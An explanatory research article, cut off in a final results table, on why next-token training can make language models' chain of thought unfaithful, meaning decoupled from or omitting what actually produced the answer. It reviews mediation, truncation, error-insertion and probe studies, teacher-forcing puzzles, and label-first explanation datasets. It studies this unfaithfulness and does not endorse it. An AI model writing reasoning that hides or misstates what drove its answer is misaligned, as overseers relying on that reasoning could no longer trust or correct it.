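# Why next-token training can produce reasoning text decoupled from the answer computation

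## What does it mean for written reasoning to be decoupled from the answer?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, many current models write out a passage of reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they state an answer. It reads like a person's working, and people use it to check the answer or to find where a mistake came in. Both uses depend on the answer having come from the written reasoning, but the network can settle the answer from the question alone and still write several paragraphs of reasoning. That reasoning is decoupled from the answer, meaning that the answer would stay much the same if the content of the reasoning were changed.

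### How models write, and how developers train them

A model handles text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and writes one token at a time. At each step, the network takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. The computation at one token can use the activations at every earlier token, but a reader sees only the tokens.

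Pretraining adjusts the network to give a high probability to each next token in an enormous body of text. It does this by lowering the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability averaged over the text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on chosen demonstrations, such as questions with worked solutions. Developers then usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With a preference reward, the score reflects how good a response looks to human raters, or to a second model trained to predict their judgements. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For example, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a model +1 for each numerically correct answer in an arithmetic task. This outcome-based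 training is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Not every model goes through every training stage. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe for Qwen 3-4B, a small open model, as pretraining, then SFT on chains of thought, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a preference reward.

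### Two routes from the question to the answer

When a model writes reasoning before its answer, the question can affect the answer by two routes. In the written route, the question shapes the reasoning, which then shapes the answer. In the direct route, the question shapes the answer inside the network without passing through the content of the reasoning. Jia and colleagues diagram the same two routes as prompt → reasoning → answer and prompt → answer.

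The standard architecture leaves both routes open, because the network can still use the question when it writes the answer. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues stopped the answer tokens from drawing on the question tokens during training updates. This closes only the shortest form of the direct route, because the activations at the reasoning tokens also depend on the question and can carry information that never appears in the written reasoning.

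How much each route contributes is something one can try to measure. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, borrow a method called causal mediation analysis. They start with a question, say whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, and make a variant of it in which Neptune replaces Vulcan. They then collect a chain of thought for each and mix the pieces. Write Acc(X, R) for the model's accuracy when it sees question X and reasoning R, with 0 for the originals and 1 for the variants:

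- indirect effect (written route) = Acc(X₀, R₀) − Acc(X₀, R₁)
- direct effect (direct route) = Acc(X₀, R₀) − Acc(X₁, R₀)

On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, GPT-4 showed an indirect effect of 40.0 points and a direct effect of 22.2. On a set of questions about cause and effect, the direct effect was larger, at 48 points compared with 29.1 for the indirect effect. The two effects are not shares of a whole, but neither is close to zero on either task. For GPT-4 at least, decoupling is therefore a matter of degree, and the degree changes with the task.

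### Unused text, omitted factors and filler

People who call a chain of thought misleading can mean several different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who call written reasoning decoupled may mean that the model does not use the text to compute its answer, which is the strict sense of the term. A related idea is post-hoc reasoning, which *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines as reasoning produced after the conclusion is already guaranteed. The two usually occur together, since text written to support a fixed conclusion cannot change it. In principle, though, a model could write its reasoning before its answer is fixed, then ignore that reasoning and compute the answer from the question. The reasoning would then be decoupled but not post-hoc. Lanham and colleagues also point out that post-hoc reasoning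 is not necessarily false. It could still correctly describe how the model reached its answer.

People who call reasoning decoupled may also mean that the model uses the text, but the text leaves out something that decided the answer. Researchers usually demonstrate this by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the hint flipped the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80 per cent of the time. They then replaced each chain of thought that omitted the hint with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than a fifth of cases, and for one model and one kind of hint it changed in 60 per cent. So some of the chains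 that omitted the hint were still helping to produce the hinted answer. Such an omission is a real fault in an explanation, but it does not show that the reasoning is decoupled from the answer.

The remaining possibility is that the tokens help even though their content does not, because each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it must answer. If so, rows of dots would work as well as sentences. Lanham and colleagues tested this on a model with 175 billion parameters and found that the dots did not improve accuracy. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which added filler tokens enabled models to solve problems they had failed before, particularly after training with dense supervision, so a model may have to learn to use the extra computation.

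What follows is mainly about unused text. The other two matter mostly because a poorly designed test can fail to distinguish them from unused text.

A chain of thought can affect the answer without being faithful, which requires the text to correctly report the factors that produced the answer. Jia and colleagues split faithfulness into three requirements. The reasoning must be sufficient, meaning that someone who reads it is left with little uncertainty about the answer. It must be complete, meaning that the question adds almost no information about the answer once the reader has seen the reasoning (I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, for prompt P, answer A and chain C). It must also be necessary, meaning that changing the reasoning changes the answer. Decoupled reasoning is not necessary, but it can still be sufficient, because a correct textbook derivation determines the answer whether or not the network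 relied on it.

These parts are hard to measure separately. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions with planted hints. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of cases, and the other model did so in 54.3 per cent. When they blocked each model's access to its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less than the other model's. They attributed this to a bias in the measure, and a second measure, based on gradients, ranked the models as expected. Acknowledging a hint and depending on the written reasoning may also be different properties, so a model could have more of one and less of the other.

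### A triangle with the wrong hypotenuse

Barez and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school exercise: find the perimeter of a right triangle whose legs measure 5 cm and 12 cm. The square of the hypotenuse is 25 + 144 = 169, so the hypotenuse is 13 and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Now suppose the model writes, partway through, that the hypotenuse is 16. A few lines later it adds a hypotenuse of 13 to the other two sides and reports 30, with no remark on the change. (The case is an illustration, not a transcript.)

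If the answer had followed from the written 16, it would have been 33, so that step did not determine the answer of 13. The obvious explanation is that the network worked out or recalled the hypotenuse directly from the two legs given in the question.

The example does not show that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. The model may well have used the written 13 to compute the final sum, in which case the direct route produced only the 13. Or the network may have computed 30 from the start and written 13 because it fits that answer. The text would be the same in either case. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may still depend on the faulty step, as scaffolding.

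The 13 may not have come from the direct route. If the model had written 169 before it slipped, it could have gone back to that line and taken the root again, which would be the written route. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows for this possibility by distinguishing errors in newly calculated numbers from errors in numbers that already appear correctly earlier in the text, which a model can repair by copying. GPT-4 recovered more often from the errors it could repair by copying. The 16 might also be an unlucky draw, since the program picks tokens partly at random and the activations may have favoured 13 all along.

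The model may also have memorised the answer, since the 5-12-13 triangle is a stock textbook example. Evidence from real cases suggests that this possibility matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) searched the answers of five models from 2024 for mistakes that a later step silently corrected. In one, GPT-4o writes the impossible equation y = 2 × y in a problem about bananas, then uses y = 2 × 70 = 140 and gets the right total. Arcuschin and colleagues list the search among their negative results, because they found silent corrections only where the model had probably seen the problem in training. Such cases made up at most 0.12 per cent of correct answers on grade-school problems, and between 0.44 and 2.07 per cent on a harder set. Barez and colleagues cite the same work for the claim that such errors are frequent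 in multi-step mathematics, which is too strong given these percentages.

The slip is still useful because it makes the two routes give different answers. When the text correctly uses 13 throughout, both routes lead to 30, so the text can't show which one produced the answer. Researchers therefore deliberately create cases where the routes give different answers.

### Three kinds of test

The simplest method is truncation. Lanham and colleagues cut a chain of thought after each sentence, from no text up to the full text, and ask the model for its answer each time. In the triangle case, one might stop the model just before it applies Pythagoras. If it still answers 30, it did not need the remaining steps. If it mostly gets the answer wrong until the last steps are included, the answer depended on those steps. How often each result occurs depends heavily on the kind of question.

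A model that did not need its written steps may still have used them. Barez and colleagues review evidence that networks contain redundant pathways, so when one is blocked, another takes over. A model might read its written 13 when the 13 is there and compute the hypotenuse internally when it is not. Truncation also removes both the content of the steps and the tokens themselves, so some studies replace the missing steps with filler. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) does this from each step onward and checks whether the answer stays the same.

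Error insertion keeps the written reasoning but adds a mistake to it. In the version by Lanham and colleagues, a language model rewrites one sentence to contain a mistake, the model under test continues the reasoning from there, and the experimenters compare its final answer with the original one. For example, they could change 13 to 16 and check whether the answer becomes 33. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) explains that if the answer changes with the altered reasoning, the model is not ignoring the reasoning. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the mistake, or it may have written that 16 must be wrong and corrected it, in which case it is still using the written reasoning. Yee and colleagues therefore sort the two cases by hand. A more serious problem is that the model probably wouldn't have written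 the altered reasoning itself. Barez and colleagues warn that the model's behaviour on such text may become unpredictable, so a changed answer could reflect the unusual text rather than the role of the step.

Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations at a chosen point. If the probe succeeds at the last token of the question, before the model has written any reasoning, and the model later gives that same answer, the answer is called pre-committed. Arcuschin and colleagues report that a leaning towards yes or no is partly present in the activations before the reasoning begins. Li and colleagues use a related technique to follow a concept through the text. They subtract the average activations on safe prompts from those on unsafe ones, then measure how closely the activations at each reasoning step line up with the difference.

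A probe finds a correlation, so it can show that information about the answer is present but not that the network uses it. If a probe read 30 from the network on the triangle question, that would be some evidence that the answer came first. But the 30 might be a provisional guess that the written steps then confirmed, and would have overturned had they come out differently. Combining methods helps somewhat. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts a step, cuts everything after it and also tracks the activations, though only on problems the model answered correctly.

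No combination of tests provides an independent record of how the network reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues name this as a key limitation of their own tests. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same difficulty and uses human experts, who marked over a thousand chains of thought as faithful or not based on signs in the text, such as skipped steps. Experts can catch a 16 that turns into a 13 this way, but not a correct derivation that the network never used.

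## What does next-token training reward in a piece of reasoning?

Pretraining and SFT lower the same next-token loss, so whatever follows from its form holds for both. Take a training text that consists of a question q, a passage of reasoning r and an answer a. Leaving aside the tokens of the question, and before any averaging, the loss on the rest is

−log p(r | q) − log p(a | q, r)

The first term adds up the loss on every token of the reasoning. It is low when the model assigns a high probability to the reasoning the author wrote, so it rewards resemblance to the corpus. If authors skip steps, or argue for a conclusion they had already reached, a model lowers its loss by writing the same way. The second term is low when the model, given the question and the reasoning, assigns a high probability to the author's answer, regardless of how the network computed that probability.

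In p(a | q, r), the reasoning r is available to the network when it predicts the answer a, but the network doesn't have to use it. If the network ignores r, p(a | q, r) is the same for every r.

The answer is also a small part of the text. If the reasoning is 200 tokens long and the answer is one token, the answer contributes only one of the 201 terms in the training loss. Most of the training signal therefore comes from predicting how reasoning of that kind is usually written.

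### Two networks with the same loss

Two networks trained on many exercises like the triangle one, with legs of 5 and 12 and a perimeter of 30, could compute the answer differently. Network A adds the three sides given in the written reasoning. Network B works out the perimeter from the legs in the question and ignores the written hypotenuse. On every correctly worked solution, both give the right answer the same high probability, so their losses on the answer are equal. Their answers differ only when the written hypotenuse is wrong. If it is written as 16, network A answers 33 and network B answers 30.

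Training can favor one network over the other only if the corpus contains such texts, and which one it favors depends on how the writer got the answer. If a student writes 16 and carries it through to 33, network A predicts the answer better. Network B does better on a textbook that has a misprinted 16 but gives the correct answer, 30. The loss depends only on output probabilities, so two networks that assign the same probabilities on the training texts get the same loss, however each one computes them.

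That leaves open which network a given training run will produce. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, makes many small changes that each lower the loss, so it tends to find solutions that can be reached gradually.

### When the question and the text point different ways

Usually neither source of information is perfect. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and each is equally likely. By the direct route, the network can guess the answer with 90 per cent accuracy. The reasoning leans towards the right answer 80 per cent of the time, without stating it outright. Suppose also that the guess and the text go wrong independently of each other. A calibrated predictor, meaning one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, then has these expected losses, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

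| Information used | Expected loss on the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| Text only | 0.500 |
| Direct guess only | 0.325 |
| Both | 0.252 |

The best predictor uses both the direct guess and the text. In 100 cases, the two agree 74 times and are right in 72 of those, so the predictor should give their shared answer a probability of 97 per cent. In the 26 cases where they disagree, the guess is right in 18 and the text in 8, so the predictor should still give the guess's answer a probability of 69 per cent.

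Suppose an experimenter rewrites the reasoning so that it points to the other answer. If the predictor treats the edited text like any other, its confidence in the original answer falls from 97 to 69 per cent. That remains its most probable answer because the direct guess is better evidence than the text. In a test that records only the most probable answer, the reasoning would appear decoupled, even though editing it moved the probability by 28 points.

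The direct route has no built-in advantage here. If the text were right 90 per cent of the time and the guess 80, the answer would follow the text. Worked solutions usually state the answer at the end of the reasoning. If the text always does this, reading the answer from it gives a loss of 0 nats, while the direct guess still gives 0.325, so training favours the written route. Lanham and colleagues note that their model also almost always stated its answer in the last steps of its chain of thought.

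However, this only moves the problem a few tokens earlier. The sentence that first states the conclusion is part of r, and the network has to predict its "yes" or "no" from the question and the reasoning so far. To do so, it again weighs the direct guess against the argument. Editing the concluding sentence should therefore nearly always change the final answer, while editing an earlier step may not, even in the same model.

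So the next-token loss is lowest when the model relies mainly on the more reliable signal where the answer is still open, and lets the weaker one have some influence. This follows from the form of the loss, not from an experiment. It assumes that training has found the best predictor, which it often does not. It also assumes that the errors are independent, which tends to overstate how much the text helps. If the text were wrong every time the guess was wrong, reading it would lower the loss only from 0.325 to 0.314.

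Written reasoning improves accuracy more on some tasks than on others. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that written reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, from 87.4 to 87.8 per cent on questions about anachronisms and from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent on logical deduction. From the derivation above, we would expect the model's answers to depend much more on the text in logical deduction than in the anachronism questions.

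*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the example. The researchers added a misleading remark, "I think the answer is X", to questions that the model, Tulu, otherwise got right, and counted how often it switched to X. After training on outcome rewards, Tulu switched on 90 per cent of arithmetic questions when it answered at once, and on 1 per cent when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, reasoning first only reduced the rate from 96 to 65 per cent. A worked sum is stronger evidence about its answer than a paragraph about a half-remembered fact. The result fits the derivation, but it doesn't test the next-token loss by itself because Tulu had other training too.

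### Training on the true earlier tokens

During training, the r in the formula is the author's reasoning, even where the model would have written something else. The network predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, not from its own predictions, a method called teacher forcing. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers like this method because errors do not build up during training and the network can process all positions in parallel.

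In use, the model continues from its own text. It learned how much to rely on reasoning from how reliable the reasoning in the corpus was, and it relies on its own reasoning to the same degree, though its own may be more or less reliable. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model trains on responses it wrote itself.

Teacher forcing may also affect what the model learns about the steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a puzzle called the path-star graph, in which several separate arms of equal length extend from a start node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. The model must write out the path from start to goal.

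*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives an example of a graph with twelve arms in which the correct path is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Under teacher forcing, the model is given node 12 when it must predict 6, so it only needs to find the connection that leads out of node 12. The same lookup gives 59 and then 2, but it doesn't give node 12, because twelve connections lead out of node 29. To choose correctly there, the model has to trace the path back from the goal, from 2 to 59 to 6 to 12, before it writes anything.

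Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. They argue that the model learns the lookup quickly, and that the later nodes then provide no further training signal. The model still has to learn the first choice, but a traceback with one faulty step predicts it no better than a random guess, so gradient descent gets no signal from a partly correct traceback. With C candidate operations for each of l steps, it has to search roughly C^l combinations.

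To test this, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of paths that were entirely correct on graphs whose arms have four nodes beyond the start. GPT-Mini is a small network trained from scratch, and GPT-2 Large is an older pretrained model.

| Model and training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
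| GPT-Mini, teacher forcing | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-2 Large, teacher forcing | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| GPT-Mini, path written backwards | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 |
| GPT-2 Large, earlier path nodes hidden | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

With teacher forcing, both models did about as well as picking an arm at random, and so did Mamba, which has a different architecture. When the path ran backwards from the goal, a model could find every node with a single lookup, and the difficulty disappeared. Hiding the earlier path nodes during training made the cheat impossible, and GPT-2 Large then learned to trace the path internally. But GPT-Mini managed this only with two arms, and no model managed it on much longer arms.

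### What the puzzle shows about steps and answers

The experiment shows that a model can learn to write each step correctly from the previous one without learning how to choose where to start. Every move in its path follows a real connection, so someone checking the moves one at a time would find no error until the path ended at the wrong node.

The trained models depended almost completely on the written text when they answered, which is the opposite of decoupled reasoning. Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first node and checked whether they wrote out the rest of that arm exactly. With ten arms, about nine in ten of these first nodes led away from the goal, yet GPT-Mini followed the arm to its end 99.8 per cent of the time. On those arms, the model wrote a different final node from the goal given in the question because the text led to it.

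The link to decoupling is less direct. In the path-star task, the decision comes before the text that would justify it. A model trained on text in that order may learn to guess the decision and then continue fluently from it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on stories would similarly introduce arbitrary conflicts and then contrive a resolution. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Teacher forcing works well when the useful steps come before the decision, as in the reversed path.

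Later work has narrowed the original claim. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective. But Frydenlund got small models to solve small path-star graphs with ordinary teacher forcing after minor changes to the data, such as mixing arms of different lengths or placing the goal partway along an arm. Neither change removes the cheat. He attributes the success to easier versions of the problem in the altered data, from which the model can build up the full traceback. None of his methods kept working as the graphs grew. Still, if the same loss can succeed or fail depending on the training text, the loss alone cannot fully explain the failure.

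Thankaraj and colleagues changed the data in another way, by copying a later piece of the path to just before the first choice, set off by special markers. They kept an almost standard next-token loss. Accuracy on graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms rose from 50, 20 and 5 per cent to 100 per cent. On a graph with two longer arms, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent when the model wrote the path directly, but reached 91 per cent when it wrote its own subgoal first.

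Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the later nodes and trained models to give only the first node. They trained each model on arms of a single length, so it could not learn easier cases first. A small network trained from scratch learned to look three steps ahead, but not four. This agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, since the shortest arms they report have four nodes beyond the start. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune, reached seven with examples in the prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off.

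In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the traceback before the answer. After only twenty training updates, these models solved graphs that needed twenty steps. Models that didn't write out the traceback were limited partly by difficulty in learning. Those trained on five-step graphs could handle up to eight steps when tested, but those trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance.

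The two-signal example took the accuracy of the direct guess as given, but in practice that accuracy depends on what gradient descent can find. Although a loss on the answer rewards an internal solution as much as a written one, training may never find the internal solution for calculations with many dependent steps. The direct guess then stays close to chance, and the written steps become the more reliable signal.

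### Do purely pretrained models depend more on their own text?

Lanham and colleagues tested models that developers had already tuned on human ratings. They suggest that base models, which have only been pretrained, might show less post-hoc reasoning. A base model learns to produce the most plausible continuation, not the most highly rated response, so it may depend more on the text it has just written. Lanham and colleagues did not test this.

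The derivation only partly supports the idea. Authors rarely argue that the answer is yes and then write no, so a base model's answer should match a conclusion the text has already stated. Before the text states a conclusion, the most plausible continuation depends on the question as well as the text so far. If the question makes the answer obvious, a good predictor of human writing will predict that the author reaches it even after a faulty step.

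*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tests whether a model follows its written steps. The model is given four lettered items in four numbered boxes and a list of swaps, and it writes the full arrangement after every swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong but valid one and let the model continue. The model had followed the edit if its later steps and answer matched the result of applying the remaining swaps to the wrong arrangement. Every arrangement can be calculated, so the steps and answer that would follow from the edit are known exactly.

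Xin compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 at five sizes, on problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. At 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the base models followed the edit 93.4, 93.4 and 97.3 per cent of the time, and the post-trained models 91.2, 94.1 and 99.6 per cent. These differences are small and vary in direction. At 1.7 billion parameters, the base model followed the edit 58.3 per cent of the time and the post-trained model 86.1 per cent, a large difference in the opposite direction to the one Lanham and colleagues suggested. But that base model was much worse at the task, and across all 25 models, following the edit correlated closely with skill at tracking the boxes.

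This is evidence against a general tendency for base models to depend more on their text, but only for a task they can hardly do without it. Without written steps, every model that could do the task at all performed at chance once there were four or more swaps. We would therefore expect both base and post-trained models to follow a wrong arrangement in the text. Xin also tested only one artificial task, with the post-trained models' thinking mode switched off, and Qwen3's post-training includes more than preference rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human ratings.

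Lanham and colleagues' suggestion matters most for questions that a model can already answer well without written reasoning. On an easy set of school science questions, their tuned model scored 96 per cent both with and without reasoning, and the reasoning changed its answer less than a tenth of the time. Whether the suggestion holds for questions like these remains open, and Xin's results can't settle it. Inserting mistakes into a base model's reasoning on such questions would be a better test.

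## Were the human explanations in training text written after the conclusion?

Many of the human explanations in training text were plausibly written after the author knew the conclusion, and in some datasets they certainly were. The next-token loss rewards a model for imitating these explanations. One common account of decoupled reasoning holds that the model therefore learns to write text that follows a decision and plays no part in making it. But the order of writing is not enough to explain decoupling, because an explanation written afterwards can still contain every step needed to reach the answer.

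### Datasets whose annotators saw the answer first

The clearest cases are datasets that researchers collected to teach models to explain. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers explain the existing labels on about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each label records whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The workers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential for that label, and then wrote an explanation around those words. The highlighting rules also depended on the label. Workers had to highlight words in both sentences for a contradiction, but could highlight words only in the second for a neutral pair.

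Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected a similar dataset, CoS-E, for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Workers saw the question, the choices and the correct answer, and responded to the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" For a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the correct choice was "have fun", and the worker wrote "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." When workers wrote only that the answer was the one correct or obvious option, Rajani and colleagues deleted those explanations and collected new ones.

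Explanations collected this way tend to reveal the answer. In CoS-E, 58 per cent of them contain it. BERT, an early language model that Rajani and colleagues used as a classifier, chose correctly 63.8 per cent of the time when given the question and the choices, and 84.5 per cent when given the human explanation and the choices but not the question. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it reached 96.83 per cent accuracy.

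Rajani and colleagues call an explanation "reasoning" if a model writes it before choosing an answer and "rationalization" if the model writes it afterwards. They hold that an explanation conditioned on the label can't count as commonsense reasoning. By that standard, the human explanations that their "reasoning" model learned to imitate are also rationalizations.

A system can still use such explanations to choose its answer. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write an explanation of a sentence pair, and another to pick the label from that explanation without seeing the pair. The best version picked the right label 81.7 per cent of the time, against 84.0 per cent for a network that chose the label first and then explained it. In the two-network version, the final choice depends entirely on the written explanation, even though every explanation in the training data was written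 after its label. However, the first network may still compute a label internally and then write an explanation that reveals it.

These datasets are also too small to have done much to shape how a large model reasons, though they show what label-first explanation looks like. At a generous twenty words per explanation, e-SNLI comes to about 11 million words, while even small pretraining experiments use billions.

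### Proofs, judicial opinions, textbook solutions and answer keys

Most people whose explanations appear in a pretraining corpus were not filling in a form, and it is harder to establish whether they reached their conclusions before writing. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) describes published proofs and judicial opinions as finished results, produced after a mathematician considered failed attempts and counterexamples or a judge weighed precedents and interpretations. The paper takes this as a premise and does not test it, but few mathematicians would dispute the part about proofs. Judges may well know the outcome when they start drafting, although drafting can change their minds.

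Textbook solutions are also normally written after the author has solved the exercise. An answer key that lists only final answers contains no reasoning. The loss on such a text is −log p(a | q), which rewards the network for getting from the question to the answer without written steps. Answer keys therefore don't teach the model to write explanations.

The order of the text also matters, because an argument can help the network predict a conclusion only if the argument comes first, as in a worked solution that ends with its answer. Mathematics texts usually state a theorem before proving it, and some judicial opinions give the outcome in the opening paragraph, so the network has to predict those conclusions before it has seen the argument.

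Some training text was written before the writer knew the answer. The mathematical web text that Ishibashi and colleagues used includes forum posts, and people post half-finished work on forums to ask where it went wrong.

### What people report about their own choices

A psychological version of the premise is that people explain their decisions badly because they don't know what caused them. The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, set in a shop and presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have played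 a part, virtually everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson found this position effect by accident, while failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They were not sure what caused it, and suggested that shoppers may hold off on choosing the first items they see. They also raised several objections themselves. People may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. In some of their other studies, the factor they manipulated may have been necessary for the response without being its most important cause, so a person who named something else could have been right. They asked for reasons seconds or minutes after the choice, so their results do not show what people could report if interrupted while deciding.

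*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual reading of the stocking study. It argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding, which people may be able to observe in themselves, with the psychological causes of that process, which they may not. It also argues that sceptics treat introspection as the same thing as reasoning or looking back. If this is right, the study is weak evidence against introspection. It is still relevant to training text, because people who write explanations are very often looking back and stating causes.

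The study supports a claim about omitted factors. A shopper's stated reason leaves out the position of the stockings, much as a model's reasoning can leave out a planted hint. Training on many such human accounts would not teach a model to mention these influences. But choosing between identical stockings involves no calculation and has no right answer to derive. The result therefore extends naturally to reviews, opinions and accounts of personal choices, but provides little evidence about worked algebra.

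Mercier and Sperber argued more broadly in 2011 that human reasoning serves mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others offer, which would explain why people look for support for what they already believe. On that view, much written argument is advocacy. But a theory of what reasoning is for doesn't establish how a given text was written. Someone adding up a bill on paper has nobody to persuade, and an advocate facing careful readers has good reason to offer steps that do lead to the conclusion.

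### Explanations that derive and explanations that only justify

The main objection to the whole argument is that how a text was written doesn't determine whether its steps lead to the conclusion. A proof is still a valid derivation if its author tidied it up afterwards. A reader who doesn't know the answer can reach it by following the steps, and a model that writes out the same steps can compute the answer along the way.

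The form of the loss supports this reply. Suppose a writer first picks the answer a to a question q, then writes reasoning r to support it. The probability of the resulting text is p(a | q) · p(r | q, a). This equals p(r | q) · p(a | q, r), which is the form a model learns when the reasoning comes before the answer on the page. Two corpora that contain the same texts in the same proportions therefore train a model identically, whichever order the writers worked in. That order can affect training only by changing the wording of the texts.

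Explanations can be sorted by their content into those that derive an answer and those that only justify it. An explanation derives the answer if someone who had only the question could have written each step in order and reached the answer at the end. It only justifies the answer if the writer needed the answer to know what to write. For a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12, using the Pythagorean theorem to find the hypotenuse, 13, and then adding the three sides to get 30 derives the perimeter. An explanation that only justifies the same answer might say, "The hypotenuse must be longer than 12, so the perimeter is more than 29, and 30 is correct." Everything before the last clause is true, but it would support 31 just as well.

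Label-first datasets contain both explanations that derive the answer and explanations that restate it. To explain why a drunk person's friends couldn't understand him, a CoS-E worker wrote that drunk people have difficulty speaking. Someone who had not seen the answer could have thought of this and then picked "slurred speech". The remark about hamburgers and a good time is closer to a restatement of the answer. In e-SNLI, one pair describes an adult who "holds a stick" and an adult who is "empty-handed". The explanation derives the contradiction by pointing out that holding a stick means using one's hands, even though the worker already knew the label.

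How easily a reader can recover the answer from an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it was written after the conclusion. The 96.83 per cent figure for e-SNLI shows that its explanations reveal their labels, but explanations written before the conclusion can do that too.

The reply is weaker when tidying moves a step to a place where nobody could have derived it. For example, a standard textbook proof that 3x + 1 approaches 7 as x approaches 2 must specify, for any permitted error ε, how close x must be to 2. It typically begins "let δ = ε/3", and then shows that if x is within δ of 2, the error is 3|x − 2|, which is less than 3δ = ε. Every line is valid, but the author found the 3 by working backwards from the last line, and a model that writes the proof in its printed order must find it before writing that line. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star puzzle has the same difficulty,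 because the first move makes sense only after tracing the path back from the goal. A tidied proof can thus train the model to rely on its written steps for most of the proof, but on internal computation or a guess for the most important step.

None of the works behind the premise measures how much pretraining text derives its conclusions and how much only justifies conclusions already reached, so the claim that models learn mostly to justify is a guess about the corpus. The mix surely varies by subject, with more derivation in worked arithmetic than in product reviews. Even a full description of the corpus wouldn't show what imitating either kind of text does inside the network.

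### Putting the missing steps back

If published text leaves out much of the thinking behind it, restoring that thinking should make the text easier to learn from. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematical web pages in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. They treated each page as the compressed result of a longer thought process and tried to reconstruct that process.

They cut each document into stretches of about eight sentences. The language model GPT-4o-mini read each stretch together with the text just before it, and wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning that the author had left unstated. On one page about a statistical method, for example, the author says that the data must first be centred on zero. GPT-4o-mini inserted the explanation that the measured variances would otherwise reflect the average of the data and not its spread.

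Ruan and colleagues then continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, using the ordinary next-token loss. They placed the thought before its stretch of text about half the time, so that the model learned to write text from thoughts, and after it the rest of the time, so that it learned to infer thoughts from text. Each version trained on about 8 billion tokens, counting repeats. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

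| Training text | Accuracy on MATH (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web text, repeated | 5.74 |
| 8 billion tokens of web text, no repeats | 11.18 |
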